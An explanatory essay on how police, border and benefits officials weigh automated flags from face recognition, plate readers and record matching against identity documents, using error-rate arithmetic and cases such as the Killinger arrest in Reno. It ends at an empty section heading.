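# When frontline officials defer to system flags over documents in hand

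## What happens when a system flag contradicts a document?

Police officers, border guards, benefits clerks and insurers' case managers often have two sources of information when they make a decision about a person. One is a flag, an automated result indicating that the person or case is suspect or ineligible, or that the person is not who they claim to be. The other is the document in hand, which is evidence that the person offers or the official can readily see, such as a licence, a passport stamp, a payslip or a medical note. The two usually agree, and the hard cases are those in which they do not.

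Suppose a man comes to a counter to renew a work permit. The clerk's screen flags his permission to stay in the country as having expired in March. He hands her a letter from the immigration authority, with his name and photograph on it, that extends the permission for three years. She can act on the flag and turn him away, accept the letter and renew the permit, or hold the decision and check further, for instance by calling the office that issued the letter. The sensible choice depends a good deal on what sort of check produced the flag, because the same flag can stand for very different findings.

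### What a flag means and how it goes wrong

Face recognition comes in two forms, which raise false flags in opposite ways. In one-to-one verification, software compares the person at the gate with a single photograph, usually the one in the passport. It scores how similar the two faces are and reports a match if the score clears a threshold. The score is not the probability that the faces belong to the same person. A failure to match raises a flag, which is false if the traveller is the true holder but scored too low, perhaps because the photograph is old or the light is bad. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also flags more honest travellers. The trade outlet Biometric Update reports on a product that performed slightly better than the middle of the field in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At a setting that lets through one impostor comparison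 in a million, it failed to match the true holder 1.08% of the time on border photographs. If a gate did as well with 10,000 honest travellers, it would falsely flag about a hundred of them.

One-to-many search starts with a picture of an unknown person and looks for that person in a database. Here the match itself is the flag, so a false match, one between two different people, points to someone uninvolved. Algorithms more readily confuse people of the same gender, age and race, and a large database holds many such people (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*). A larger database also increases the risk simply because each search makes more comparisons. By the approximation in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), which suits some algorithms better than others, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison becomes about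 one false match in every ten searches of a database of 100,000 faces. The wanted person may also not be in the database at all, in which case a search that always returns its best candidate will return the wrong person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tries to solve this problem with a second test of whether the top candidate is likely to be the right person.

A number-plate reader photographs a passing car, turns the image into characters and compares them with a "hot list" of plates that police want to find. An alert therefore means that one string of characters resembles another. It is some distance from there to "this driver stole this car", and errors get in along the way:

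- The camera misreads the plate. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) describes software that kept reading a 9 as an 8, and so kept taking one innocent driver's plate for that of a stolen vehicle.
- The system is loose on purpose. According to an explanation quoted by Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, police want alerts on partial matches because a partial plate is sometimes all they have. A list entry of 34 DTM can thus bring up a car with the plate 34 10 DTM, and it falls to the officer to notice the difference.
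- The list is out of date. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) counted 161 alerts in two months where the camera had read the plate correctly and the car was not stolen. The police department's reply, as given in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, was that other police forces and owners are often slow to clear a plate after a car turns up.
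- The plate is on the wrong car. Thieves swap plates, and the Los Angeles review also counted 24 stolen plates on vehicles that nobody had reported stolen.

A single incident can combine several of these, and CBS News found that plate-reader mistakes often mix machine error with human or administrative error.

Record matching compares a person's entry in one database with their entry in another, or with what they have declared, and flags any difference. Outdated entries cause much of the trouble. SAVE, a US Department of Homeland Security service that states now use to check the citizenship of whole voter rolls, looks first at Social Security data. People born abroad often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration has historically relied on them to report the change in person, according to PolitiFact. Those who never did so can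 still be listed as noncitizens. The agency has long warned that its data "do not provide definitive information on U.S. citizenship", a caveat that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute, quotes. A missing entry has the same effect. The Department of Homeland Security had better citizenship records, but SAVE could not search them without an immigration number, which voter registration forms do not ask for.

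Matching can also combine different people's records by mistake. The Home Office's *Immigration* (2024), a minister's written answer to the British Parliament, describes "merged identity", in which one record in an immigration database contains data from two or more people. The department had found around 46,000 records with an identity problem. A second Home Office answer a month later put that at 0.02% of the records. An official dealing with one of those people may see nothing on the screen to suggest that the record is wrong.

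A prediction from past cases differs from other flags because it means that cases with similar features tended to end in a certain way, not that the software has found a fact about this person that contradicts the document. Fraud risk scores and estimates of how many days of care a patient will need are both predictions of this kind. Such a prediction can summarise past cases fairly and still be wrong about a patient, for example if the medical note describes a complication that the model has no field for. Algorithms can also pick up bias from historical data and perpetuate it, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) point out in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Fixed rules, which involve no learning, go wrong where their assumptions do not fit. A rule that spreads a year's earnings evenly over twelve months will flag a fruit picker who truthfully reported no income in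 January.

### How documents fail

Officials also have reasons to distrust documents. A forger can invent a document or alter a real one. Morphing is a subtler fraud, in which someone blends two faces into one photograph so that both people can pass as the holder (Grother's slides describe the detection task as "two people in one face?"). If the issuing authority accepts that photograph, the passport is genuine in every other respect.

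Someone can use a borrowed identity without tampering with the document, as long as it is genuine and they look enough like its owner. Comparing a stranger with a photograph is harder than it feels. Howard and colleagues cite error rates above 10% for unfamiliar faces. An officer's visual comparison of passport and traveller is therefore weak evidence, and software may also fail when the resemblance is close. Twins are the extreme case, and NIST (2022) separately evaluated whether algorithms can tell them apart.

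An expired card is usually weak evidence of a person's current status, but the right it records may continue. When Britain moved immigration status online, the government allowed airlines and other carriers to accept expired residence cards from December 2024. In a letter, the3million and ILPA (2025), a group for EU citizens in the UK and an association of immigration lawyers, welcomed this measure but listed faults in the online system. The online record can also be out of date. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* describes a man whose account still showed an expired student visa after he had obtained a spouse visa.

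Some documents are genuine and current but do not prove the point at issue. A driving licence does not show that the driver owns the car, and one month's payslip from one employer settles little if the flag concerns a second job. Another person's deception can also cast doubt on honest papers. In one British case, the Home Office had mixed up two men's files. According to the lawyers' account in Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man* (2025), the other man's history of false identities made it harder for the innocent man to show who he was.

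### Deference, override and the four outcomes

Agencies keep a human in the decision partly for conflicts like these. As Howard and colleagues write, an operator can rule out a match using other information, which the matching software does not have. Whether operators do so has to be tested empirically.

Deference means acting on the flag although other evidence contradicts it. Override means deciding against the flag. Neither word implies a mistake, since an officer can be right to trust the flag over a forged licence. Automation bias does imply a mistake. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define it as undue deference by people who disregard contradictory information or do not search thoroughly for more. A clerk who never asks whether someone has a letter contradicting the flag therefore shows automation bias as much as one who reads the letter and ignores it. They distinguish automation bias from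 selective adherence, the habit of following automated advice more readily when it fits a stereotype one already holds.

The official at the counter does not know whether the flag is right. There are four possible outcomes, because the flag may be right or wrong and the official may follow it or accept the document instead.

| | Official follows the flag | Official overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|
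| **Flag is right** | Right deference: the false or irrelevant document fails | Wrong override: an impostor or ineligible person gets through |
| **Flag is wrong** | Wrong deference: an innocent or entitled person loses liberty, money or a right | Right override: the person goes on as before |

American election clerks have faced conflicts between flags and documents when using SAVE, a federal system for checking citizenship, as The Texas Tribune and ProPublica reported. Missouri told its counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote before anyone had confirmed the findings, and hundreds of the flags were wrong. Although this was formally a hold, it could have the same effect on a citizen with an election coming as accepting a wrong flag. A hold is neutral only if the person keeps what they had in the meantime. The election board in St. Louis, on its attorney's advice, changed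 nobody's status. In Boone County, the second person on clerk Brianna Lennon's list of 74 flagged voters had a registration form initialled by her own employee, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. The list later shrank to 33 and no longer included him.

Some flags were right. In Denton County, Texas, 14 flagged voters had marked on their forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had wrongly registered them anyway. Cases in which officials overrode a correct flag are harder to find. Some Texas clerks chose not to remove people who failed to answer a request for proof of citizenship. Any noncitizens among them would be such cases, but the investigation identifies none.

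A flag can be useful even when it is a poor basis for a decision. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports an examination of SAVE in which 22% of flagged people turned out to be citizens. Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026) covers an assessment that SAVE is flawed but valuable to election officials as an initial screen. Official figures in The Washington Times (2026) put SAVE's accuracy at 98%, which is consistent with the 22% because the accuracy figure is a share of all queries, while the 22% is a share of flags alone.

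### Why public cases are mostly failures

Some of the four outcomes leave more evidence than others. When an official wrongly defers to a flag, the victim knows what happened, and there is often a lawsuit and video. When a camera misreads a plate and the officer sensibly leaves the driver alone, the driver never hears about it. When an official wrongly overrides a flag, the impostor who benefits has good reason to keep quiet.

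Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) collects cases of drivers wrongly stopped after plate-reader errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States from mistaken face matches by March 2026. Both sources are good evidence that such failures happen and of how they unfold, but they don't give a failure rate because nobody has compared the failures with the number of alerts or searches that officers handled correctly.

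Agencies' own records often fail to fill the gap. In Los Angeles, the in-car software stored "no action taken" whenever an officer selected nothing, so that entry, which covers 4,575 of 5,911 plates, includes both officers who decided not to act and officers who forgot to record what they did. It is also unclear what happened with the 161 cars that were not stolen. 404 Media reported that their drivers were pulled over, but the inspector general wrote only that officers confirmed the plates and later investigation cleared the vehicles. In Britain, Narita, writing for ILPA, says the Home Office has repeatedly declined to publish how many errors people report in its online visa records, and calls the reports that reach campaigners "only the tip of the iceberg".

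Complete counts are rare, but they are more useful than collections of striking cases because they provide totals. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 plate alerts and found 1,011 misreads, none of which led to a stop or arrest. This is about as clear a record of correct overrides as exists, but it comes from the department itself, and the camera maker told reporters that Roseville's cameras sat higher and farther from traffic than it recommends. The tally also doesn't include correct alerts that staff wrongly dismissed. The Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office (2026) checked more than 2 million voter records and confirmed 27 noncitizens.

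Even a complete list of flagged voters can leave it unclear how many flags were wrong. Of the 84 voters flagged in Denton County, 12 proved to be citizens, 14 had declared that they were not, and the other 58 had no clear status. If all 58 are noncitizens, 14% of the flags were wrong; if all are citizens, 83% were. The county's elections administrator removed the voters who had not sent proof by the deadline, but suspects that most of the people on the list were citizens.

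## How much should the flag and the document each count?

In Denton County, somewhere between 17% and 86% of the flags were right. An official who faces a contradictory document first needs an estimate of this share, called the flags' precision, because it is the chance that the flag is right before considering the document. How much the document changes that chance depends on how easily the person could have produced it even if the flag were right.

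Face recognition is the easiest case to work through because NIST publishes error rates for it, but the reasoning also applies to number plates and benefit records.

### Why a similarity score is not a probability

Each developer of face recognition software uses its own scale for similarity scores. Grother's (2026) NIST slides, *Face Recognition*, list the scores four algorithms gave one pair of photographs of John Lennon: 6803.72, 0.4118, 2521 and 0.562. The first two were strong matches and the last two were failures, so a score of 0.41 from one algorithm was better evidence than 0.56 from another.

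To interpret a score, we need to know how often photographs of two different people score that high. With the first two algorithms, fewer than one in two million such pairs would score as high as the Lennon photographs did, but with the algorithm that returned 2521, nearly half would. Scores also tend to rise with the size of the database, according to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), so the best candidate from a search of millions may score high and still be the wrong person.

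An official who has a match needs to know the chance that the two people are different. The false match rate, even when accurate, is instead the chance that the software will match two people who are different. If one stranger in a million would match, the odds against this man being a stranger are not necessarily a million to one, because the software may have made several million comparisons before it picked him out.

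Developers can turn raw scores into likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one account is true than if the other is. The conversion must be calibrated by fitting it to many pairs whose true identities the developer knows. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) covers the same step for voices, where systems also start with a similarity score. Forensic examiners like likelihood ratios because other people can test them, according to *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), and they sometimes translate ranges of them into words such as "weak" or "strong". But even a well-calibrated ratio measures only the weight of the evidence. To get a probability, someone still has to combine it with how likely a match was beforehand.

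### How precision depends on the list and the crowd

Grother gives the example of a casino that compares each visitor with 500 known cheats, at a false match rate of one in a million. The 500 comparisons give each visitor about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a false alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also depends on how many cheats turn up. If five do and the software catches them all, half of the alerts are correct, and if none do, every alert is wrong.

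In a larger, invented example, a venue compares 20,000 visitors a day with a list of 10,000 people, which makes 200 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, it gets 2 false alerts. If 20 people on the list come that day and the software catches 90% of them, it also gets 18 true alerts. So 18 of the 20 alerts are right, and the odds are 9 to 1 that a flagged visitor is on the list.

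Those odds depend heavily on the threshold, the length of the list and how many people on it turn up. If the venue lowered its threshold until the false match rate was one in a million, the default in NIST's one-to-one tests according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, it would get about 200 false alerts and at most 20 true ones. If it kept the strict threshold but made the list ten times as long, and the same 20 people turned up, precision would fall from 90% to 47%. Precision would fall just as far with the strict threshold and the original list if only two of the people on it came that day.

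How often an alert is right depends heavily on how many listed people are in the crowd, as British police figures show. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% per face from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The regional news site South East Londoner reported that 0.56% of the force's alerts in 2025 were false. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That one false alert was also 0.0003% of the faces scanned, but it was 100% of the alerts. One alert is far too few to judge a system by, but it does show that a system can have a tiny error rate per face whatever share of its alerts are right.

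Detectives often search for an unknown face without a threshold, and then every search for someone outside the database produces a false lead. Precision in these searches depends heavily on how often the person sought is in the database. If that person is there half the time, and the software ranks them first in 90% of those cases, then 45 of every 100 searches will have the right person at the top and 55 will have someone else.

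### What the document adds

Now suppose that a flagged visitor at the invented venue shows a driving licence in a different name from the one on the list, and that the register of the office that issued it confirms the licence. (A face match and a driving licence conflicted in a similar way before an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada.)

To show such a licence, a listed person would need a genuine one in another identity, perhaps borrowed from someone who looks like him or obtained by deceiving the issuing office. Suppose one listed person in 1,000 has one, a probability of 0.001. An innocent visitor would nearly always have one, say with probability 0.95, because a few leave theirs at home. The licence is therefore 950 times more probable if the visitor is innocent. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the flag become odds of 9 to 950, and the chance that the flag is right falls to about 1%.

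It may be easier to count people over 1,000 such days:

| | On the list | Not on the list | Chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged visitors | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Those with a licence in another name that the register confirms | 18 | 1,900 | about 1% |
| Those with an easily forged card in another name that nobody checks | 5,400 | 1,900 | 74% |

One confirmed licence can overturn odds of 9 to 1 that an alert is correct, though people may find this hard to accept. Either the alert is false, as one in ten are, or a listed person has a confirmed licence in another identity, as only one in a thousand would. A false alert is much more likely.

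The last row assumes that three in ten listed people would carry a forged card in another name. In that case, the flag is still more likely to be right than the card. The officer may see much the same card in both cases, but checking it against the register changes the answer from 74% to 1%.

The answer depends on the 0.001, the share of listed people who could show a confirmed licence in another identity, and nobody has measured it. If the share were one in 100, the chance that the flag is right would be about 9%. If it were one in ten, the chance would be close to even. The share might be closer to one in ten on a list of suspected identity fraudsters than on a list of people who cheat at cards, so a genuine licence should count for less against a fraud list.

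The licence also has to contradict something in the shop's record to count against the flag. Shops sometimes list a thief whom they know only from a camera still. They then have no name to compare with the licence, and the thief is about as likely to have a genuine one as any other customer. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however carefully the officer checks the card. To clear himself, an innocent customer would need evidence about the theft, such as proof that he was somewhere else.

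How sure officials should be before acting on a flag depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose an agency regards detaining an innocent visitor as ten times as bad as letting a listed one in. It should detain people only when the chance that the flag is right exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91%. The alert alone gives a 90% chance, just short of that threshold. If the agency regards the two errors as equally bad, the threshold drops to 50%, and the visitor with the unchecked card will be detained. Calling the register is a small burden compared with either error, and it could change the decision under either policy.

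### Evidence that only repeats the flag

An officer who receives an alert will naturally compare the visitor's face with the photograph. If they look alike, he learns very little, because the software flagged the visitor for that likeness, but he may feel that he has confirmed the match.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the officer would judge "same person" for 90% of true matches and 10% of random pairs of strangers. The strangers in false alerts are the closest resemblances in 200 million comparisons, so the officer might accept 80% of them. The likelihood ratio is then 90 to 80, which raises odds of 9 to 1 only to about 10 to 1. Using the 10% figure would mistakenly give a ratio of 9 and raise the odds to 81 to 1. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied without adjustment only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the visitor is on the list,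 one piece doesn't change the probability of the other.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Their 104 student volunteers learned a man's face by sorting photographs, took a one-minute break and then looked at a line-up of six pictures, one at a time. Each line-up included either the man or the closest look-alike that face recognition software found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The students picked the right man about 55% of the time when he was there. They picked the look-alike 8% of the time when it came from the smallest set and 20% when it came from the largest.

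Dividing these figures gives a rough likelihood ratio. Students were almost seven times as likely to pick the right man as to pick a look-alike from the smallest set, but less than three times as likely when the look-alike came from the largest set. Students who picked someone from the largest-set line-ups were no less confident. The students worked from memory and saw the faces of only eight men, so the ratios would differ for an officer who can compare a visitor with a photograph directly. But real searches also cover far more faces. Argueta and colleagues note that the search behind the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs.

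A second algorithm is less independent of the first than it seems. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, ran ten versions of one algorithm, trained on the same photographs and differing only in their random starting points. They searched a database of about 13,000 people with good-quality pictures of people who were not in it. Two of the versions agreed on a wrong person about 35% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed about once in 13,000 searches. All ten agreed on a wrong person about 6% of the time, compared with 99.9% on the right person when that person was in the database. Agreement among all ten is therefore useful evidence that the person is in the database, with a likelihood ratio of around 17, though agreement among ten independent algorithms would be much stronger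 evidence.

Better evidence comes from facts the software did not use. Apparent sex and rough age help little, because false matches tend to share them with the listed person. Height, an exact date of birth, a signature or an entry in a register are better. Suppose the list gives the wanted man's height as 1.88 metres and the visitor is 1.70. If a gap that large would occur for 1 in 100 listed people, because of a typing error for example, and for half of innocent look-alikes, it is 50 times as likely if the visitor is innocent. For the visitor with the unchecked card, this alone would cut the chance that the flag is right from 74% to about 5%.

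Such evidence can also count against the visitor. If his licence shows a different name but the wanted man's exact date of birth, the officer should become more suspicious, since few innocent look-alikes would share it. A clear difference between the faces can be much stronger evidence than a likeness, which adds little. Grother suggests that people may be better than software at ruling out a match when they find a small feature that appears in only one picture.

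Documents and databases can repeat one another. A bank card adds little evidence to a forged licence if the bank relied on that licence to open the account. Two systems that show a voter as a noncitizen count as one piece of evidence if both took that status from the same old Social Security entry.

### What NIST measures, and what happens in the field

NIST's headline figures come from tests in which the testers fix the rate of one kind of error and measure the other. The testers chose the one-in-a-million error rate in the one-to-one tests by setting the threshold, so it is not a finding about the software, and any operator can set a different threshold.

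Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the lowest rate of missed people in the one-to-many tests was 0.07%, on a database of 12 million police photographs. According to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's account of the tests, the threshold allows a false alert in 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database. This may suit a police force that runs a few searches a day. At the invented venue, 20,000 visitors would set off 60 false alerts at that rate. Even if the software flagged all 20 listed people, three alerts in four would be wrong.

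Field results also differ from laboratory results because the pictures are worse. The software works best on a face turned almost straight towards the camera. Grother shows that both kinds of error rise as the head turns, and that a tiny image, 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between strangers. Pangelinan and colleagues found the opposite problem when they set a threshold on good pictures and kept it for badly degraded ones. The software recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the database. A poor picture can therefore make a false alert or a missed person more likely, depending on the algorithm and the threshold, so an officer cannot discount every alert from a blurry camera by the same amount.

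False match rates also vary between groups of people. Grother reports results for a 2023 algorithm at one fixed threshold, comparing people with others of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, Kenyan women aged 20 or under in about 1 in 200, and Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites NIST's finding that false alert rates can differ between groups by a factor of 10 or even 100.

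The make-up of the list also matters. In another of Grother's examples, a list contains 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is one in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is one in 10 million. If 1,000 unlisted people from each group walk past, the software will falsely flag about 200 from the first group and 8 from the second. If there are also 20 correct alerts in each group, precision is 9% in the first and 71% in the second, although the equipment and the threshold are the same. Something like this may have happened at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Regulators found more false alerts in its stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

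Precision in the field can also be very good. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) begins with four deployments in January, in which cameras compared about 61,000 faces with a list of roughly 16,840 people. At the invented venue's false match rate, those billion or so comparisons would have produced ten false alerts, but the log lists 33 alerts, none of them false. By South East Londoner's figure, 87.5% of alerts in 2020 were false, so an officer whose view of the alerts dates from then would now be badly wrong.

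Such records also have gaps. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 15 alerts in the city centre on 12 December 2025 and a false alert rate of zero. The force counts two of the 15 as true but unconfirmed. If both were wrong, precision that day was 87% rather than 100%. Readers can calculate precision from either force's log, but not how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert.

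### What the official would need to know

To weigh the flag against the document properly, an official would need to know the false match rate at the threshold in use, for pictures of this quality and people like this one. He would also need to know the length of the list, how many people the system has checked, and roughly how many listed people pass by. For the document, he would need to know how often listed people carry one like it, which nobody may have counted. A typical alert contains only a name, a photograph and perhaps a score. Some of the missing facts are unavailable to anyone at the time. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that an investigator with a face from surveillance footage cannot know in advance whether that person is in the database.

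Agencies could spare officials most of the arithmetic by counting outcomes. HMRC, the British tax authority, has measured the precision of one of its data matches, and the police logs allow a similar calculation. A clerk who has been handed a letter needs to know how often flags proved right when the person showed a letter that the issuing office then confirmed. Overall precision may not tell her this, because even if 95% of "permission expired" flags are right, most of those may concern people who never produce a letter. An agency could measure this by recording, for each flag, what document the person offered, whether anyone checked it and how the case ended.

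## What do police do when identification contradicts a match?

In September 2023 a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger because he believed a face match, even though Killinger's driving licence gave a different name and state records confirmed the licence. The fullest account is the *Complaint* (2025) by Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper, which quotes the officer's body camera footage with time stamps. It argues one side's case, so the recorded words are stronger evidence than the lawyer's reading of them.

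### Two valid licences and one face

Killinger, a UPS lorry driver, had been playing craps at the Peppermill casino for a few hours when a security guard greeted him as "Mike" and asked for identification. Killinger showed his licence, and according to the complaint the guard apologised and backed off. The guard had correctly overridden the match, but moments later other guards surrounded Killinger, handcuffed him and accused him of being a man whom the casino had banned that March for sleeping on the premises. It is unclear why the licence satisfied the first guard and not the others.

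So far this is Killinger's own account. The recording covers what happened after Officer Richard Jager arrived. The guards told him that their face recognition software had matched Killinger to the banned man, and Jager repeatedly described this to colleagues as a "100 percent match". He seems to have thought the match was certain, but a similarity score can't establish that. He had Killinger's licence and a copy of the banned man's, and at first he reasoned that one must be fake. He went outside and asked for a records check, which showed that both licences were valid and neither man had an arrest record.

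That left two explanations. Either two men looked alike, or one man had obtained two genuine licences. Jager phoned his supervisor, who said they would have to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager then went through both explanations and doubted that Killinger was who he claimed to be, "because their software is pretty cool" and because he was acting suspiciously. He had a feeling Killinger had "got a hookup with the DMV", the state's licensing office. According to the complaint, the supervisor accepted this and did not ask what other identification Killinger had.

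Keyser-Cooper writes that it never dawned on Jager that the software might be wrong, but her own quotations show that he considered this and found a corrupt contact at the licensing office easier to believe. A corrupt contact was almost certainly the less likely explanation. Both licences were of a type that Nevada issues only to people who appear in person with a passport or birth certificate, a social security card and two proofs of residence. To get two of them, one man would need either an accomplice in the office or two convincing sets of papers. A false match requires only that two men happen to look alike, and a casino that scans its customers has many opportunities to come across such a pair.

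Jager also counted the likeness twice, once from the software's match and once from his own comparison of the photographs. He told Killinger that the computer "makes the same determinations that my feeble human brain does". The two licences contained facts that the software had not used. According to the complaint, Killinger was four inches taller than the banned man, fifty pounds heavier and between five and seven years younger. He also had endorsements to drive buses and double trailers. When he asked Jager to compare the endorsements, Jager confirmed that only Killinger's licence had them. Jager's arrest report still called the two men's details "fairly similar", with eye colour the only major difference.

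The complaint says Killinger also had a bank card and one of the casino's own player's cards in his pocket, and a vehicle registration, a payslip and a union card in his car. When he mentioned the payslip on camera, Jager replied that fingerprints were the only way. Keyser-Cooper argues that a few minutes with these papers would have settled the matter. That may overstate their value, because they would have shown that his name was Killinger, but on Jager's theory a man called Killinger could have used a second identity in March. Height was better evidence, because a man can gain fifty pounds in six months but not grow four inches. The police could also have tried to reach the banned man, whose valid licence gave an address.

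Jager told Killinger he didn't know what to think, and told a jail employee he more or less believed Killinger. But under the procedure he was following, that doubt became a reason for arrest. If Killinger had admitted to being the banned man, he would have received a citation, much like a parking ticket, and gone home. Because Killinger denied it, Jager decided he could not identify him, and his report cited a department order under which an unidentified person does not qualify for a citation. By the camera's clock, 26 minutes passed between their first exchange and the announcement that Killinger was going to jail.

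Jager booked him as "John Doe", but a fingerprint check at the jail identified him as Killinger. He spent nearly four hours that night in handcuffs and went home after about 11 hours in custody. The city still prosecuted him for trespassing under his own name, although the casino had never banned anyone of that name. A judge dismissed the charge that November but let the city refile it within a year, because the prosecutor said the police fraud unit was still looking into the case.

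### What the lawsuit has brought out

The casino settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. In July 2025 he sued Jager, alleging among other things that the officer had fabricated evidence. The central allegation is about the arrest report, which said Killinger had presented "conflicting identification" when every document he showed was in one name. Jager may have meant that the two licences conflicted, though the casino supplied the second one.

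Jager testified under oath in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a summary by Killinger's lawyers, which says Jager took full responsibility and accepted that such an arrest needed corroboration and that this one had none. He also testified that the department customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses as identification. *AI facial-recognition lawsuit* (Conrad and Hackbarth, 2026) reports that he apologised to Killinger and acknowledged that he had received no training on such arrests. Reno's police held a training session in September 2025, two years after the arrest and two months after the lawsuit began. Officers were taught that a face match alone is not probable cause, the reasonable grounds American police need for an arrest.

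In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du gave Jager qualified immunity for the arrest itself. This doctrine protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The claims of fabrication, malicious prosecution and excessive force against him continued, and Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that by October the city's liability depended on how it trained its officers. By then, Burt reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, were supporting Killinger.

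The lawsuit could also show how common such arrests are. Killinger's lawyers allege thousands of unlawful arrests, but the only count to emerge is far smaller. Conneller (2026) reports in *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged* that Reno police cited or took away 168 people after matches at the Peppermill. Killinger has asked the court for their names to find out whether the software misidentified others. The city objects on privacy grounds and says that only 16 of the incidents came before his arrest. That may help the city in court, where the question is what it should have known by September 2023, but it also means that about 150 incidents came afterwards, many of them perhaps before anyone had trained the officers.

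A Reno detective has testified that she concluded Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger and was then ordered not to write a report about it. *Incident 1311* (2025), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms linked to AI, reproduces the opening of the local news story about her testimony. If her account is right, the department's files would make its record look better than it was.

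### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

The match in Shaun Thompson's case was an easier mistake to make, because the system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the police watchlist. Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past a police face recognition camera near London Bridge in February 2024. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the press summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

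Brothers can be hard to tell apart with documents as well as with software. An officer who compares a man's face with his brother's photograph will probably see a likeness, and a bank card with the same surname may look like confirmation. The first name and date of birth distinguish them. Fingerprints would too, so the officers' request for them made sense. The problem was that they threatened an innocent man with arrest if he refused, based on a flag that was wrong.

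Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for to count as proper law under the European Convention on Human Rights. On 21 April 2026 two judges dismissed the claim. They found that the policy allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior authorisation. The judges concluded that these limits were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

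The claim concerned only a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, nearly seven months after Thompson's stop, so the judges were not asked to decide whether the officers treated him properly. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to consider how their policies affect different groups. The court also said that it was not judging the merits of face recognition as a policing tool. Most of the safeguards the judges relied on apply before an officer approaches anyone. The ruling is therefore good authority that London's police may run these cameras under the current policy, but it offers little guidance to an officer when a suspect's passport contradicts an alert.

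### Chrisanna Elser and a correct plate reading

In Colorado in 2025, a police officer accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a parcel. He relied on doorbell footage of the theft and on number-plate cameras, which had correctly recorded her vehicle in the area. Elser said she had evidence that would clear her, but he would not look at it. She compiled the evidence herself and sent it to the police, who withdrew the charge.

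Checking the plate by eye, the usual remedy for a plate alert, would have made things worse here because the plate was right. The officer misjudged what the match proved. Everyone who drove through the area at about that time would have left the same kind of record, so it did little to distinguish the thief from other drivers. Elser's evidence about her movements and appearance was much more informative, and it was available at the first conversation.

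The officer later received a reprimand for his manner towards her, not for his use of the footage. Colleagues who read it would not learn that a car's presence in a town is weak evidence of theft, or that they should look at any evidence the suspect offers.

### The first check that could have ended it

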